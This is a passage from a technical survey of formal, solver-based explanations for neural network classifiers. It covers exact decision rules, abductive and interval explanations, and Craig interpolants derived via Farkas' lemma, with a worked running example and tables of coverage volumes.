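    max{a, b} = a + ReLU(b − a)   and   min{a, b} = a − ReLU(a − b),

and a layer can pass on a value a unchanged as ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). With outputs o1 = F and o2 = 0 and ties going to c1, the region of c1 is the set we started from. For the two triangles, F is max{x1 − x2 − 1, x2 − x1 − 1}, which equals |x1 − x2| − 1.

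The condition is that the formula has no strict inequalities, so that the set includes its boundary. Some such condition is necessary. The outputs of a ReLU network are continuous, so if there are two classes and ties go to c1, the whole decision boundary belongs to c1. The set 1 ≤ x1 < 2 is semilinear but includes only one of its two endpoints, so it cannot be a decision region of a two-class network. It can be a decision region of a three-class network, for example one with outputs o1 = x1 − 2, o2 = 0 and o3 = 1 − x1. If ties go to the lowest-numbered class, class 2 wins exactly where 1 ≤ x1 < 2.

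Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, characterise the semilinear functions, including those that jump, as the functions built from linear expressions with rational coefficients and one extra function, which takes three numbers x, y and z and returns y if x > 0 and z otherwise. Networks of ReLU neurons and step neurons can compute all semilinear functions of one variable, where a step neuron outputs 1 if its sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Grohe and colleagues note that ReLU networks with one input and no step neurons compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions, so in one dimension step neurons are needed only for functions that jump.

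### How long the exact formula can get

In the heart-attack classifier that Labbaf and colleagues trained, most of the 2^50 (about 1.1 × 10^15) conceivable activation patterns are geometrically impossible. Each of the 50 hidden neurons divides the 13-dimensional input space in two along a hyperplane, the flat surface where the neuron's sum is zero, and 50 hyperplanes cannot cut that space into 2^50 pieces.

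Lines in a plane show why. Two lines make at most four pieces. A third line crosses them at two points at most, which divide it into three sections, and each section cuts one existing piece in two. That makes seven pieces, although three neurons have eight patterns. The same argument shows that n hyperplanes in d dimensions make at most

    C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For n = 50 and d = 13 the sum is 527,046,644,056, or about 5.3 × 10^11. The network is linear on each piece. If every piece needed its own case, with 50 atoms for the pattern and one for the class, the formula would have about 2.7 × 10^13 atoms.

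One such case has 51 atoms, which is also the average length of the explanations that three of the five interpolation algorithms of Labbaf and colleagues returned for this network. For the digit classifier, with 200 hidden neurons and 10 classes, one case has 200 + 9 = 209 atoms, and the same three algorithms averaged 209.0. For a classifier of obesity levels with 40 hidden neurons and 7 classes, one case has 46 atoms, and the averages were between 45.8 and 46.1. The match suggests that these algorithms produce roughly one inequality for each hidden neuron and one for each competing class, though equal lengths do not prove it.

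5.3 × 10^11 is only an upper bound on the number of pieces. Hyperplanes may coincide or run parallel, as in the network for |x1 − x2|, where both neurons share one line and make two pieces instead of four. Some pieces may also lie outside the feature space. In the running example, two planes could make four pieces, but the cube contains only two. The formula can also be much shorter than one with a separate case for every piece, because neighbouring cases merge and pieces that belong entirely to another class drop out.

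Some networks reach the bound. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a lower bound on the maximum number of pieces for networks with any number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer, this lower bound equals the sum above, so some network of the same shape as the heart-attack classifier has all 5.3 × 10^11 pieces. Each additional layer of 50 neurons multiplies the lower bound by 3, the whole-number part of 50/13.

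Typical networks seem to have far fewer pieces than the most extreme ones. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, before training, the average number of pieces along any straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Its theory and experiments suggest that the number also stays far below exponential after training. These findings are more informative about deep networks than about the heart-attack classifier, which has only one hidden layer. In such a network, a line crosses each hyperplane at most once, so it passes through at most 51 pieces, even if the network has 5.3 × 10^11 in total.

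The number of flat pieces in the decision boundary matters more for an exact rule. Except in degenerate cases, the rule needs only the inequalities that belong to these boundary pieces, though it may have to repeat them. The running example has one boundary piece and the network for |x1 − x2| has two. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) gives an algorithm for counting boundary pieces exactly. In its experiments, the number of boundary pieces during training was largely independent of the total number of pieces, so a network with a huge total may still have a fairly short rule. Networks with fewer boundary pieces also tended to be more robust.

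### A proposal to describe whole classes

Most work on formal explanations describes only part of a region. In *Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving*, Beyene and Sahu (2022) instead ask for a formula φ_c that covers a whole class and excludes all the others, which amounts to a classification rule. They want it in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of "ands"), the form that the construction above produces.

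They write their two requirements as constrained Horn clauses. These are implications that contain an undefined predicate, and the solver's task is to find a definition that makes all of them true. Here the undefined predicate is φ_c:

    x_i(v) → φ_c(v)            for each x_i that describes inputs of class c
    φ_c(v) ∧ x_j(v) → false    for each x_j that describes inputs of another class

Beyene and Sahu derive their descriptions from extracted rules rather than from the network's weights. They run an off-the-shelf rule extraction tool on the network, and a Java program then translates the rules into Horn clauses. A solution is therefore exact for the extracted rules, but it can be wrong about the network wherever the rules are wrong. They probably chose this approach partly for speed, since they cite a running time of about 50,000 seconds for verifying one property of a network with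 300 ReLUs.

Beyene and Sahu's own example, a driving network in the CARLA simulator, shows the gap. The network steers by a camera image, but they extract rules using only positions, speeds and directions of movement. Two scenes can match in all of these and still produce different images, so even a perfect extraction tool could not capture the network exactly in such rules. In four traffic scenarios, the tool extracted between 1,382 and 12,414 rules, and solving took between 123 and 2,575 seconds. These runs tested collision avoidance, a safety property. Beyene and Sahu report no computed φ_c, so the proposal remains untested as a method of explanation.

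### Curved boundaries

Some networks use a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose x1 and x2 range over [0, 4] and a network assigns c1 where σ(x1) + σ(x2) ≥ 1.5. The decision boundary is then a curve from about (0.07, 4) through (1.10, 1.10) to (4, 0.07). No linear formula describes this region exactly, because finitely many linear inequalities can only produce boundaries made of flat pieces. Many linear formulas are still space explanations of c1, for example x1 ≥ 1.1 ∧ x2 ≥ 1.1.

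An exact description needs a richer language that includes the exponential function, and reasoning in that language is much harder. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that its first-order theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Nobody has proved decidability without assuming the conjecture.

*Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (Kinn and Petersen, 2026) covers a general setting that includes such languages. A structure on the real numbers is o-minimal if every subset of the number line that its formulas define is a finite union of points and intervals, which excludes boundaries that oscillate forever. Composing definable functions gives definable functions, so many kinds of networks fit this setting. Kinn and Petersen prove that ReLU networks can approximate such decision regions if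 the boundaries are smooth enough. If the functions that describe the boundary of an n-dimensional region have m continuous derivatives, a network of size proportional to ε^(−(n−1)/m) is enough for an average error of ε over the feature space. With 13 features and m = 2, the exponent is −6, so making the error ten times smaller multiplies this size by a million. The approximating network has an exact linear formula, but a property proved for that network may not hold for the original.

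For proofs about the original network, Kolárik and colleagues suggest over-approximating smooth activation functions by linear constraints. In the example we can use the fact that, for z between 0 and 4,

    0.5 + 0.12z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.5 + 0.25z.

In the solver's query, two such inequalities replace each equation a = σ(z). The new query allows every combination of values that the network can produce and some that it cannot. If it has no solution, neither does the exact query, so the explanation is correct. A solver can then prove that x1 + x2 ≥ 4.17 guarantees c1, because the two lower lines add up to slightly more than 1.5.

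The formula x1 + x2 ≥ 4.08 also guarantees c1, but these constraints are too loose to prove it. At (4, 0.08), they allow the neurons to output 0.98 and 0.51, whose sum is below 1.5. The solver would return these values as a counterexample, although the true sum is about 1.502. Dividing the range of z into shorter intervals, each with its own lines, would tighten the constraints but add more cases.

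### Rounded arithmetic

The exact rule of the running example can fail on a computer because floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation. For example, at the point (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), exact arithmetic makes 6x1 + 5x3 and 4x2 both equal to 1.6, so the two outputs are tied and the class is c1. In standard double precision, however, −0.1 + 0.4 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and subtracting 0.2 gives h2 = 0.10000000000000003. Four times this is slightly more than h1 = 0.4, so o1 is slightly negative, o2 is slightly positive, and the program returns c2.

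The cause is the order of the operations, not the lack of an exact binary form for 0.1, because exact arithmetic on the stored values also gives a tie. A program that subtracts x3 from x2 first gets 0.1 for h2 and returns c1, so the same network can assign different classes to this point on two machines that add in different orders.

A safety margin can protect a space explanation from such errors. One checks whether o1 < o2 + δ is possible, rather than o1 < o2, where δ is larger than any rounding error in the difference between the outputs. If it is impossible, the class also holds for the program. The margin excludes a thin layer along the decision boundary, so a formula proved this way cannot be an exact classification rule.

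### How, how likely and why

A formula over the input features describes where a class holds and leaves open how the network arrives at it. On the square [0, 4] × [0, 4], the output |x1 − x2| can also come from three hidden neurons,

    o1 = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2),

and this network has the same exact rule as the one with two. Grohe and colleagues call a query model-agnostic if its answer is the same for any two networks that compute the same function. Whether a network could lose a certain neuron without much change in its output is not a model-agnostic question. For such questions they use another language, FO(SUM), whose variables range over neurons and which can add up weights.

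The formula also doesn't indicate which inputs are likely. The space explanation x1 + x3 ≥ 4 covers half of the cube, but if x1 and x3 are below 1 in all real cases, it applies to none of them. For the digit classifier, most points in the 784-dimensional feature space look like random noise, and the proof treats them the same as handwritten digits.

Averages over the feature space are difficult to express even in much stronger languages. Grohe and colleagues prove that no formula of first-order logic over the reals, even with quantifiers and multiplication, can test whether the integral from 0 to 1 is zero for every continuous piecewise linear function. Their proof takes two finite sets of points and builds a function with an upward spike at each point of one set and a downward spike of the same size at each point of the other. The integral is zero exactly when the two sets have equally many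 points, and first-order logic cannot compare the sizes of arbitrary finite sets. One can still compute the volume of a particular region by other means. For example, the region for c2 takes up 4/45 of the cube.

In their tutorial, Kolárik and colleagues write that some relations in their heart-attack explanations, such as the one between chest pain and the number of major vessels, resemble real-world phenomena and also come with provable guarantees. These guarantees cover only the network's behaviour, so they do not establish causal claims. If an explanation of "high risk" requires cholesterol above some threshold, the proof shows that the network assigns high risk to everyone who satisfies the formula. It does not show that these people are at high risk, since the network may be wrong, or that lowering their cholesterol would help them. The dataset has only 303 patients, so some of the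 relations the network learned may be coincidences, and a solver would prove that the network follows those too.

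## Fixed values, intervals and general linear constraints

Abductive and interval explanations predate space explanations and use only a small part of this language. Kolárik and colleagues treat them as space explanations whose formulas must have a certain form. This restricts the shape of the impact space, and so how much of a decision region one explanation can cover.

### Fixing features at the sample's values

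Let s be a sample that the network assigns to class c, and let X be a set of features. The abductive explanation for X is the conjunction of the equations x_i = s_i for all features i in X, provided that this formula is a space explanation of c. It is minimal if no proper subset of X also gives a space explanation of c. Its impact space is a flat slice of the feature space through s, with one dimension for each feature outside X. If X contains at least one feature, the slice has zero volume.

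In the running example the sample is (1, 1, 3), and we can test every set of features by hand with the exact rule 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2. If x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, the left side is 21 and the right side is at most 16. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the left side is at least 6 and the right side is 4. If x2 = 1 and x3 = 3, the left side is at least 15 and the right side is 4. So fixing any two of the three features at their sample values guarantees c1. Fixing only one is not enough, because the network assigns (1, 4, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 4, 3) to c2. The sample therefore has three minimal abductive explanations, and the impact space of each is a line segment that crosses the cube.

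The usual algorithm starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one at a time. It frees a feature and uses a verifier to check whether any point that agrees with the sample on the remaining fixed features belongs to another class. If no such point exists, the feature stays free; otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. This takes one verifier call per feature. The final set of fixed features is minimal because freeing more features can only add counterexamples, so a feature that had to stay fixed at its turn still has to be fixed at the end.

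The result depends on the order in which we try to free the features. The first of the three we try is freed, and the other two must then stay fixed. Someone who sees only "x2 = 1 and x3 = 3" might conclude that x1 doesn't matter to the network, but trying x2 or x3 first would have left that feature out of the explanation and kept x1 in.

The order in which features are freed can also affect the length of the explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where x2 and x3 together form a minimal explanation but x1 alone forms another. An algorithm that frees x1 first never finds the shorter one. The standard remedy is to try freeing the least important features first, so that the important ones are still fixed when no more can be freed. The tool VeriX estimates importance by the network's sensitivity to each feature, and other researchers use scores from heuristic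 explanation methods. Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, because computing the explanation requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

### Fewer calls to the verifier

For an image with 784 pixels, the basic algorithm makes 784 calls, and each call can be slow. Several methods instead use binary search to find the next feature that has to stay. Kolárik and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of k·log m calls, where m is the number of features and k is the size of the largest minimal explanation. Ignoring constant factors, 784 pixels and k = 20 give about 190 calls, while k = 200 gives about 1,900, more than the basic algorithm makes.

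VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, uses binary search to look for batches of consecutive irrelevant features, which gives the same result as deleting features one at a time but with fewer calls. It can also run an adapted version of QuickXplain, an older algorithm for finding small conflicting sets of constraints. This takes longer but can find smaller explanations. Boumazouza and colleagues regard VeriX+ as the best existing compromise between explanation size and running time for neural networks.

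Known counterexamples also reduce the number of calls. If changing one feature is enough to change the class, that feature belongs to every abductive explanation, and the algorithm can keep it fixed without a call. If changing two features together is enough, the algorithm must keep one fixed once it has freed the other. At (1, 1, 3), changing any two features together is enough, so after the algorithm frees one feature, it must keep all the others fixed and needs no further calls.

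### Explanations that hold near the sample

A distance-restricted explanation also requires the input to lie within a distance ε of the sample. It needs fewer equations because it has fewer points to exclude.

If we measure distance by the largest change in any single feature, the decision boundary is 11/9 away from (1, 1, 3), as computed earlier. For any smaller ε, we need not fix any features. For ε = 2, fixing x2 alone or x3 alone is enough, but fixing x1 alone is not, because (1, 3, 1) is within distance 2 and belongs to c2. For ε = 3, the condition covers the entire cube, so we must again fix two features. A short explanation of this kind may therefore be due to a small ε rather than a simple network.

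With this measure of distance, the condition restricts each free feature to an interval around its sample value, so the impact space is a box. With Euclidean distance, the impact space is part of a ball. Its formula contains squares of features, so it is outside linear real arithmetic, though Kolárik and colleagues still count it as a space explanation.

### Widening the values into intervals

An interval explanation says l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for each feature i in X and leaves the other features free. Its impact space is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For the running example, Kolárik and colleagues give

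    1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 ∧ 3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4.

Inflated explanations, which Izza and colleagues introduced in 2023, start from a minimal abductive explanation and enlarge the features' sets of allowed values until none can be enlarged further. In principle these sets may have gaps. For example, the earlier network assigns c1 where |x1 − x2| ≥ 1, so for the sample (0.5, 2), with x2 fixed at 2, x1 can be anywhere from 0 to 1 or from 3 to 4. An interval explanation can cover only the values from 0 to 1. Kolárik and colleagues note that the 2023 paper considers only intervals for continuous features, despite the general definition.

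The algorithm widens the features one after another, so the order matters a second time. Suppose we start from x1 = 1 ∧ x3 = 3 and widen x1 first. With x3 still at 3, the rule requires 6x1 + 15 ≥ 16, so x1 can go down to 1/6. Then x3 cannot go below 3 at all, because x1 has used up the slack. If we widen x3 first, it can go down to 2, and x1 has to stay at 1 or above. The three abductive explanations and two orders for each give six results:

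| Features fixed at first | Widened first | Inflated explanation | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x3 | x3 | x1 ≥ 1 ∧ x3 ≥ 2 | 37.5% |
| x1, x2 | x2 | x1 ≥ 1 ∧ x2 ≤ 1.5 | 28.1% |
| x1, x3 | x1 | x1 ≥ 1/6 ∧ x3 ≥ 3 | 24.0% |
| x2, x3 | x2 | x2 ≤ 3.75 ∧ x3 ≥ 3 | 23.4% |
| x1, x2 | x1 | x1 ≥ 2/3 ∧ x2 ≤ 1 | 20.8% |
| x2, x3 | x3 | x2 ≤ 1 ∧ x3 ≥ 0.8 | 20.0% |

All six boxes are correct and none can be enlarged any further, yet the largest has almost twice the volume of the smallest. The largest possible box around the sample is x1 ≥ 1 ∧ x2 ≤ 3.25 ∧ x3 ≥ 1.4, which fills 39.6 per cent of the cube. The algorithm cannot find that box because every minimal abductive explanation leaves one feature unconstrained, and the box constrains all three.

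### Onestep and Twostep

The 2023 algorithm moves each bound outwards by a fixed increment and calls a solver after every move. Small increments require many calls, while large ones can leave the bound well short of the boundary. Rocha Filho and colleagues' Onestep method uses optimisation instead. To set the upper limit for a feature, it uses a MILP solver to find the smallest value above the sample's at which some allowed point changes class, then places the limit just below that value. It finds the lower limit in the same way.

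Onestep still lets the first feature take all the slack. For one iris flower, which a linear classifier identified as the species setosa, it returned

    2.51 ≤ sepal width ≤ 4.40 ∧ 1.00 ≤ petal length ≤ 1.40 ∧ 0.10 ≤ petal width ≤ 0.30.

The flower's own petals are 1.4 long and 0.3 wide, so neither upper limit has moved. The second method, Twostep, first widens each interval by a fraction p of the available room, then widens all of them as far as they will go. This raised the two limits to 1.73 and 0.38, but required the sepal width to be at least 2.84. The new box contains 13 flowers from the dataset instead of 8.

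We apply both methods to the running example, starting from x1 = 1 ∧ x3 = 3. With x1 first, Onestep gives the box with 24.0 per cent of the cube, and Twostep with p = 0.5 gives 28.3 per cent. With x3 first, Onestep gives 37.5 per cent and Twostep gives 35.1 per cent. So Twostep reduces the effect of a bad order, but it can cover slightly less of the cube when the order is good.

Rocha Filho and colleagues found much the same in their experiments. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on each of 12 datasets and counted how many instances each explanation covered. For the linear classifiers, average coverage rose by up to 41.55 per cent on a dataset of banknotes and fell by up to 1.38 per cent on one about students' knowledge. For the neural networks it never fell. The largest gain was 72.60 per cent, on a dataset of 214 glass samples, but only from 1.46 covered instances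 to 2.52. Every explanation covers the instance it explains, so the average number of other instances covered rose from about 0.5 to 1.5. Twostep took up to about two and a half times as long as Onestep, but its average time per explanation never exceeded five seconds. They did not run the 2023 algorithm for comparison, so the advantage over it rests on the argument about increments.

### What boxes lose on a slanted boundary

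Kolárik and colleagues draw the impact spaces of their three examples but do not measure them. The volumes below, like those in the previous table, come from elementary geometry and the exact rule for c1.

| Explanation of c1 | Impact space | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 ∧ x3 = 3 | line segment | 0% |
| 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 ∧ 3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4 | box | 18.75% |
| largest box containing the sample | box | 39.6% |
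| x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | prism | 50% |
| x1 + x3 ≥ 3.2 | larger prism | 68% |
| 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2 | whole decision region | 91.1% |

Each of the last three formulas has one inequality, so the additional volume comes from the slant of the boundary, not from a longer formula. Even a box that does not have to contain the sample can cover at most 41.1 per cent of the cube, which is less than half of the region. For c2, such a box can cover at most 2/9 of the region.

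Joining several boxes with "or" helps, but slowly. Take the triangle x1 + x2 ≤ 1 in the unit square. Any box inside it can grow until one corner is at the origin and the opposite corner is on the slanted side. With n such boxes, n corners divide the slanted side into n + 1 sections, and below each section a small triangle remains uncovered. If the sections have widths d0, …, dn, which add up to 1, the uncovered share of the large triangle is

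    d0² + d1² + … + dn².

The uncovered fraction of the triangle is smallest when all the widths are equal, and it is then 1/(n + 1). So n boxes cover at most n/(n + 1) of the triangle. One box can cover half, nine can cover 90 per cent, and covering 99 per cent takes 99 boxes. No finite number of boxes covers the whole triangle, although the single atom x1 + x2 ≤ 1 does.

The loss is much greater in many dimensions. With d features, the corresponding region is x1 + … + xd ≤ 1 with no feature negative. It has volume 1/d!, and the largest box inside it is a cube with edges of length 1/d. The cube covers d!/d^d of the region, which is 50 per cent for two features, 22 per cent for three and about 0.002 per cent for 13, the number in the heart-attack data. This case is unfavourable because every feature contributes equally to the boundary. If the boundary depended on only one feature, a single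 box could cover the whole region.

Rocha Filho and colleagues report coverage consistent with this. On their five widest datasets, with 13 to 34 features, the neural network explanations covered between 1.00 and 1.07 instances on average, so almost nothing beyond the instance itself. Twostep hardly changed this. The shape of the boxes is probably only part of the reason, because a few hundred points are thinly spread in 30 dimensions and even a fairly large region may contain few of them. But the researchers met the same difficulty when they tested on artificial points. For most datasets, they changed each feature by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two widest, they reduced this to 0.001, having warned that with many features a larger change could leave both methods covering no points.

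### The case for boxes

Interval explanations remain popular for good reasons. An interval explanation has at most two inequalities per feature, so for the heart-attack network it never needs more than 26, roughly half the average length of the unsimplified formulas from three of the interpolation algorithms. A doctor can also check the limits on age without looking at cholesterol. (Rules from Anchors, a sampling method, have the same convenient form but no proof.)

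Boxes are also easy to measure and draw. The volume of a box is the product of its widths. If we plot only two of its features, we get the same rectangle whether we fix the others at the sample's values or let them vary within their limits. For a slanted region, the two methods can give very different pictures, and neither shows the whole region.

Because the intervals are independent, a box cannot express a trade-off between features. Under the formula x1 + x3 ≥ 4, a low x1 is acceptable if x3 is high enough to compensate. An interval explanation has to give each feature a limit that works for every value of the other feature within its own limits.

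The standard question in neural network verification is whether the class can change when the input moves within a small box around a sample. Testing an interval explanation means answering the same question for a different box. This gives intervals a practical advantage, because researchers can test them with verifiers that many groups have spent years improving, such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Much recent work on formal explanations aims to reduce the computation these verifier calls need.

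### Simplifying the solver's problem

In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) do a quick calculation before each solver call, using interval arithmetic to pass intervals through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible output for the predicted class is above the highest possible output for every other class, the feature can be left free without calling the solver.

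If we free x2 in the running example and keep x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, the first hidden neuron outputs 5. The second neuron's sum lies between −4 and 0, so it outputs 0. This gives o1 = 5 and o2 = −5, so o1 is larger for every value of x2. If we then free x1 as well, we know only that o1 is between −1 and 11 and o2 is between −11 and 1. These ranges overlap, so the solver has to check whether o1 is always larger. The intervals still help, because a neuron whose sum cannot change sign no longer needs a binary variable.

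Gomes and colleagues compared this method with the original deletion algorithm on 14 networks trained on five datasets. Both produce the same explanations. On a six-layer network for small images of digits, the total time for 180 images fell by 89 per cent, from 3,505 to 376 seconds. The new method was slower on eight of the 14 networks, most of them small. For the largest MNIST network, solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, but the total was still 2,513 seconds for 20 images. Almost all of the remaining time was spent outside the solver, although Gomes and colleagues describe this overhead as minimal. A faster implementation might reduce the totals considerably.

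Queiroz and colleagues simplify the problem by dividing the range of a feature in half and checking each half separately. Within one half, some neurons may always be active or always inactive, which again removes binary variables. A counterexample in either half shows that a feature has to stay. They tested this on networks with two to four hidden layers of 16 neurons, halving the ranges of up to three randomly chosen features to divide the feature space into up to eight parts.

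The best result was on a four-layer network for heart disease, where three slices reduced the time by 40 per cent, from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds. Slicing made every two-layer network slower. On a four-layer network for car data, it removed no binary variables and increased the time by about a fifth, so depth alone was not enough for a gain. The choice of features probably matters, but because they were selected at random, we cannot tell which ones are worth slicing.

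### Freeing many features at once

Both methods go through the features one at a time. Testing each feature separately, in parallel, and freeing all those that pass would be faster but unsound. At (1, 1, 3), each feature passes on its own, but freeing any two breaks the guarantee. FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, avoids this problem by estimating the combined effect of freeing a batch of features.

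It works on distance-restricted explanations. A fast verifier first computes a linear upper bound on how far each rival class can get ahead of the predicted one. For the running example with ε = 1.5, x1 and x2 range over [0, 2.5] and x3 over [1.5, 4]. The first hidden neuron is always active there. The sum of the second lies between −6.5 and 1, and we can replace its ReLU by the straight line that lies just above it on that range. The result is

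    15(o2 − o1) ≤ −76x1 + 16x2 − 46x3 + 104.

At the sample the right side is −94, so c1 has a margin of 94. Letting x1 vary can reduce this margin by at most 76, because x1 can fall by 1. Letting x2 vary can reduce it by 24, and x3 by 69. We want to free as many features as possible while keeping the total reduction within 94, which is a version of the knapsack problem. The only pair that fits is x2 and x3, with a total of 93. FAME's certificate would free both in one step and leave x1 = 1 as the explanation, without needing an order of features.

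However, the bound may be too loose. For ε = 2, the same calculation gives a margin of 26 and possible reductions of 52, 32 and 68 from freeing each feature, after multiplying by 9 instead of 15. Each reduction exceeds the margin, so the calculation frees nothing, although fixing x2 alone or x3 alone is enough. FAME reduces such failures by working with smaller domains, in which only a limited number of features may vary at once, and by testing the leftover features individually. To count the unnecessary features that remain, Boumazouza and colleagues search for counterexamples that prove a feature necessary and, if required, finish with VeriX+.

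FAME reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+ on medium-sized and large networks. It also reports the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a much deeper type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. FAME's verifier can run on graphics processors, while the exact solvers used by VeriX+ cannot. Each explanation is still a list of pixels to hold fixed, and its guarantee holds only for perturbations of up to ε.

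## How the formulas are computed and what shape they take

The methods in the previous section choose the form of the explanation first, then use a verifier to determine how far it can be extended, feature by feature. Labbaf and colleagues instead write the sample as a formula, use an SMT solver to prove that the class cannot change, and derive a more general formula from the proof. The shape of that formula depends on which proof the solver finds and which algorithm is used to derive the formula from it.

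### From a sample to an interpolant

For a sample s of class c, let φ_s be the conjunction x1 = s1 ∧ … ∧ xm = sm. As before, ψ describes the network, the domains and the condition that the class is not c. The formula φ_s ∧ ψ is unsatisfiable, as running the network once on s shows. The proof of unsatisfiability is more useful than the result because it rarely depends on everything in φ_s. For example, if x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 in the sample, the proof may use only the weaker fact that 2x1 + x3 ≥ 5.

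A Craig interpolant can be computed from the proof that two formulas A and B contradict each other. It is a formula I that follows from A, contradicts B and contains only variables that A and B share. Here A is φ_s and B is ψ. Since I contradicts ψ, every input that satisfies I belongs to c, so I is a space explanation. Since I follows from φ_s, the sample satisfies it. The shared variables are the input features, so I contains no variables for hidden neurons. The same holds if A is another space explanation, such as a box or an earlier interpolant, and I then covers every input that A covers.

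Program verifiers have long used interpolants to guess loop invariants, which are properties that hold on every pass through a loop. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, unrolls two passes of a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. Formula A describes the first pass, and formula B describes the second pass ending in a negative result, which should be impossible. The interpolant is a condition that holds after the first pass and guarantees that the second doesn't end in a negative result. One possible interpolant is b ≥ 1, a single inequality about one of the program's five variables. With a classifier, the sample replaces the first pass and the network replaces the second.

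### Farkas' lemma

The solver's proof splits the problem into cases, mostly by whether each ReLU is active. Every case ends in a set of linear inequalities with no common solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees a short certificate for this. If the inequalities a_j·x ≤ b_j have no common solution, there are multipliers k_j ≥ 0 such that

    Σ k_j·a_j = 0   and   Σ k_j·b_j < 0.

In other words, one can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up so that all variables cancel and a false statement about numbers remains. *Proof Tree Preserving Interpolation* (2017) uses the lemma in this form. If some inequalities are strict, the false statement may also be 0 < 0. Finding the multipliers takes almost no extra computation, because solvers can read them off the table that their simplex procedure maintains, as *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) notes.

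To get an interpolant for one case, we add up only the inequalities that come from A. Blicha, Hyvärinen and colleagues explain why this works in *Using linear algebra in decomposition of Farkas interpolants* (2021). The sum follows from A because the multipliers are not negative. It contradicts B because adding B's share gives the false statement. Any variable that occurs only in A must already have cancelled, since B contains no terms that could cancel it.

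Here is the calculation for the sample (1, 1, 3) in the running example. The solver has to rule out o1 < o2, which is the same as h1 < 4h2. It can do so in three cases:

- If the first neuron is inactive, ψ requires 2x1 + x3 ≤ 0. From the sample we have x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3. With multipliers 2 and 1 these add up to 2x1 + x3 ≥ 5.
- If the first neuron is active and the second is not, ψ requires both 2x1 + x3 > 0 and 2x1 + x3 < 0. The contradiction lies within ψ, so the sample contributes nothing.
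- If both are active, ψ requires 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 < 0. From the sample we have x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≥ 3. With multipliers 6, 4 and 5 these add up to 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17.

A counterexample would have to fall under one of the cases, so an input is safe if it is excluded from all of them. The interpolant is therefore

    (2x1 + x3 ≥ 5) ∧ (6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17).

Geometrically, *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* describes a linear interpolant as a plane that separates two polyhedra. One of the polyhedra here is a single point, the sample, and both planes pass through it. They could just as well stand further away. The dual algorithm swaps the roles of A and B and negates the result, which moves each plane until it touches the other polyhedron. The first case contributes ψ's own inequality 2x1 + x3 ≤ 0 and the third contributes 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 < 0. Negating them gives

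    (2x1 + x3 > 0) ∧ (6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0).

Both thresholds have dropped to 0, and the formula now covers the whole decision region of c1 except the origin. A third algorithm takes a factor f between 0 and 1 and places the planes in between. With f = 0.5, the thresholds are 2.5 and 8.5.

A real solver may return a different interpolant, because it may find a different proof. In a footnote, Labbaf and colleagues give an interpolant that contains (2x1 + x3 ≥ 7) ∧ (x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 2). This fits the running example at the sample (3, 2, 1), where the sums of the two hidden neurons are 7 and −2. The second inequality does not involve the outputs, so the solver apparently ruled out an active second neuron directly from the sample.

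### Five algorithms

The experiments use five algorithms, which Labbaf and colleagues call "stronger", "strong", "mid", "weak" and "weaker". Applied to the same A and B, each algorithm gives a formula that implies the next algorithm's formula, so the impact spaces grow from "stronger" to "weaker". For the proof above, the algorithms give the following results, with volumes again calculated using elementary geometry.

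| Algorithm | How it works | Result for (1, 1, 3) | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | keeps the sample's inequalities separate | x1 ≥ 1 ∧ x2 ≤ 1 ∧ x3 ≥ 3 | 4.7% |
| strong | adds them up (Farkas) | thresholds 5 and 17 | 37.9% |
| mid | factor 0.5 | thresholds 2.5 and 8.5 | 69.4% |
| weak | dual of strong | thresholds 0 and 0 | 91.1% |
| weaker | dual of stronger | same as weak | 91.1% |

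The first algorithm is based on an observation in *Efficient Generation of Craig Interpolants in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2009). Inequalities need to be added together only to cancel variables that B does not contain. When there are none to cancel, keeping the inequalities separate gives a stronger interpolant.

Blicha and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that always finds such a split if one exists. They motivate it with a program that starts with x = 0 and y = 0, then repeatedly adds y to x and 1 to y. The task is to prove that x never becomes negative. A model checker that uses ordinary Farkas interpolants tries x + y ≥ 0, then x + 2y ≥ 0, then x + 3y ≥ 0, and never finishes. With the split interpolant x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0, it succeeds at once.

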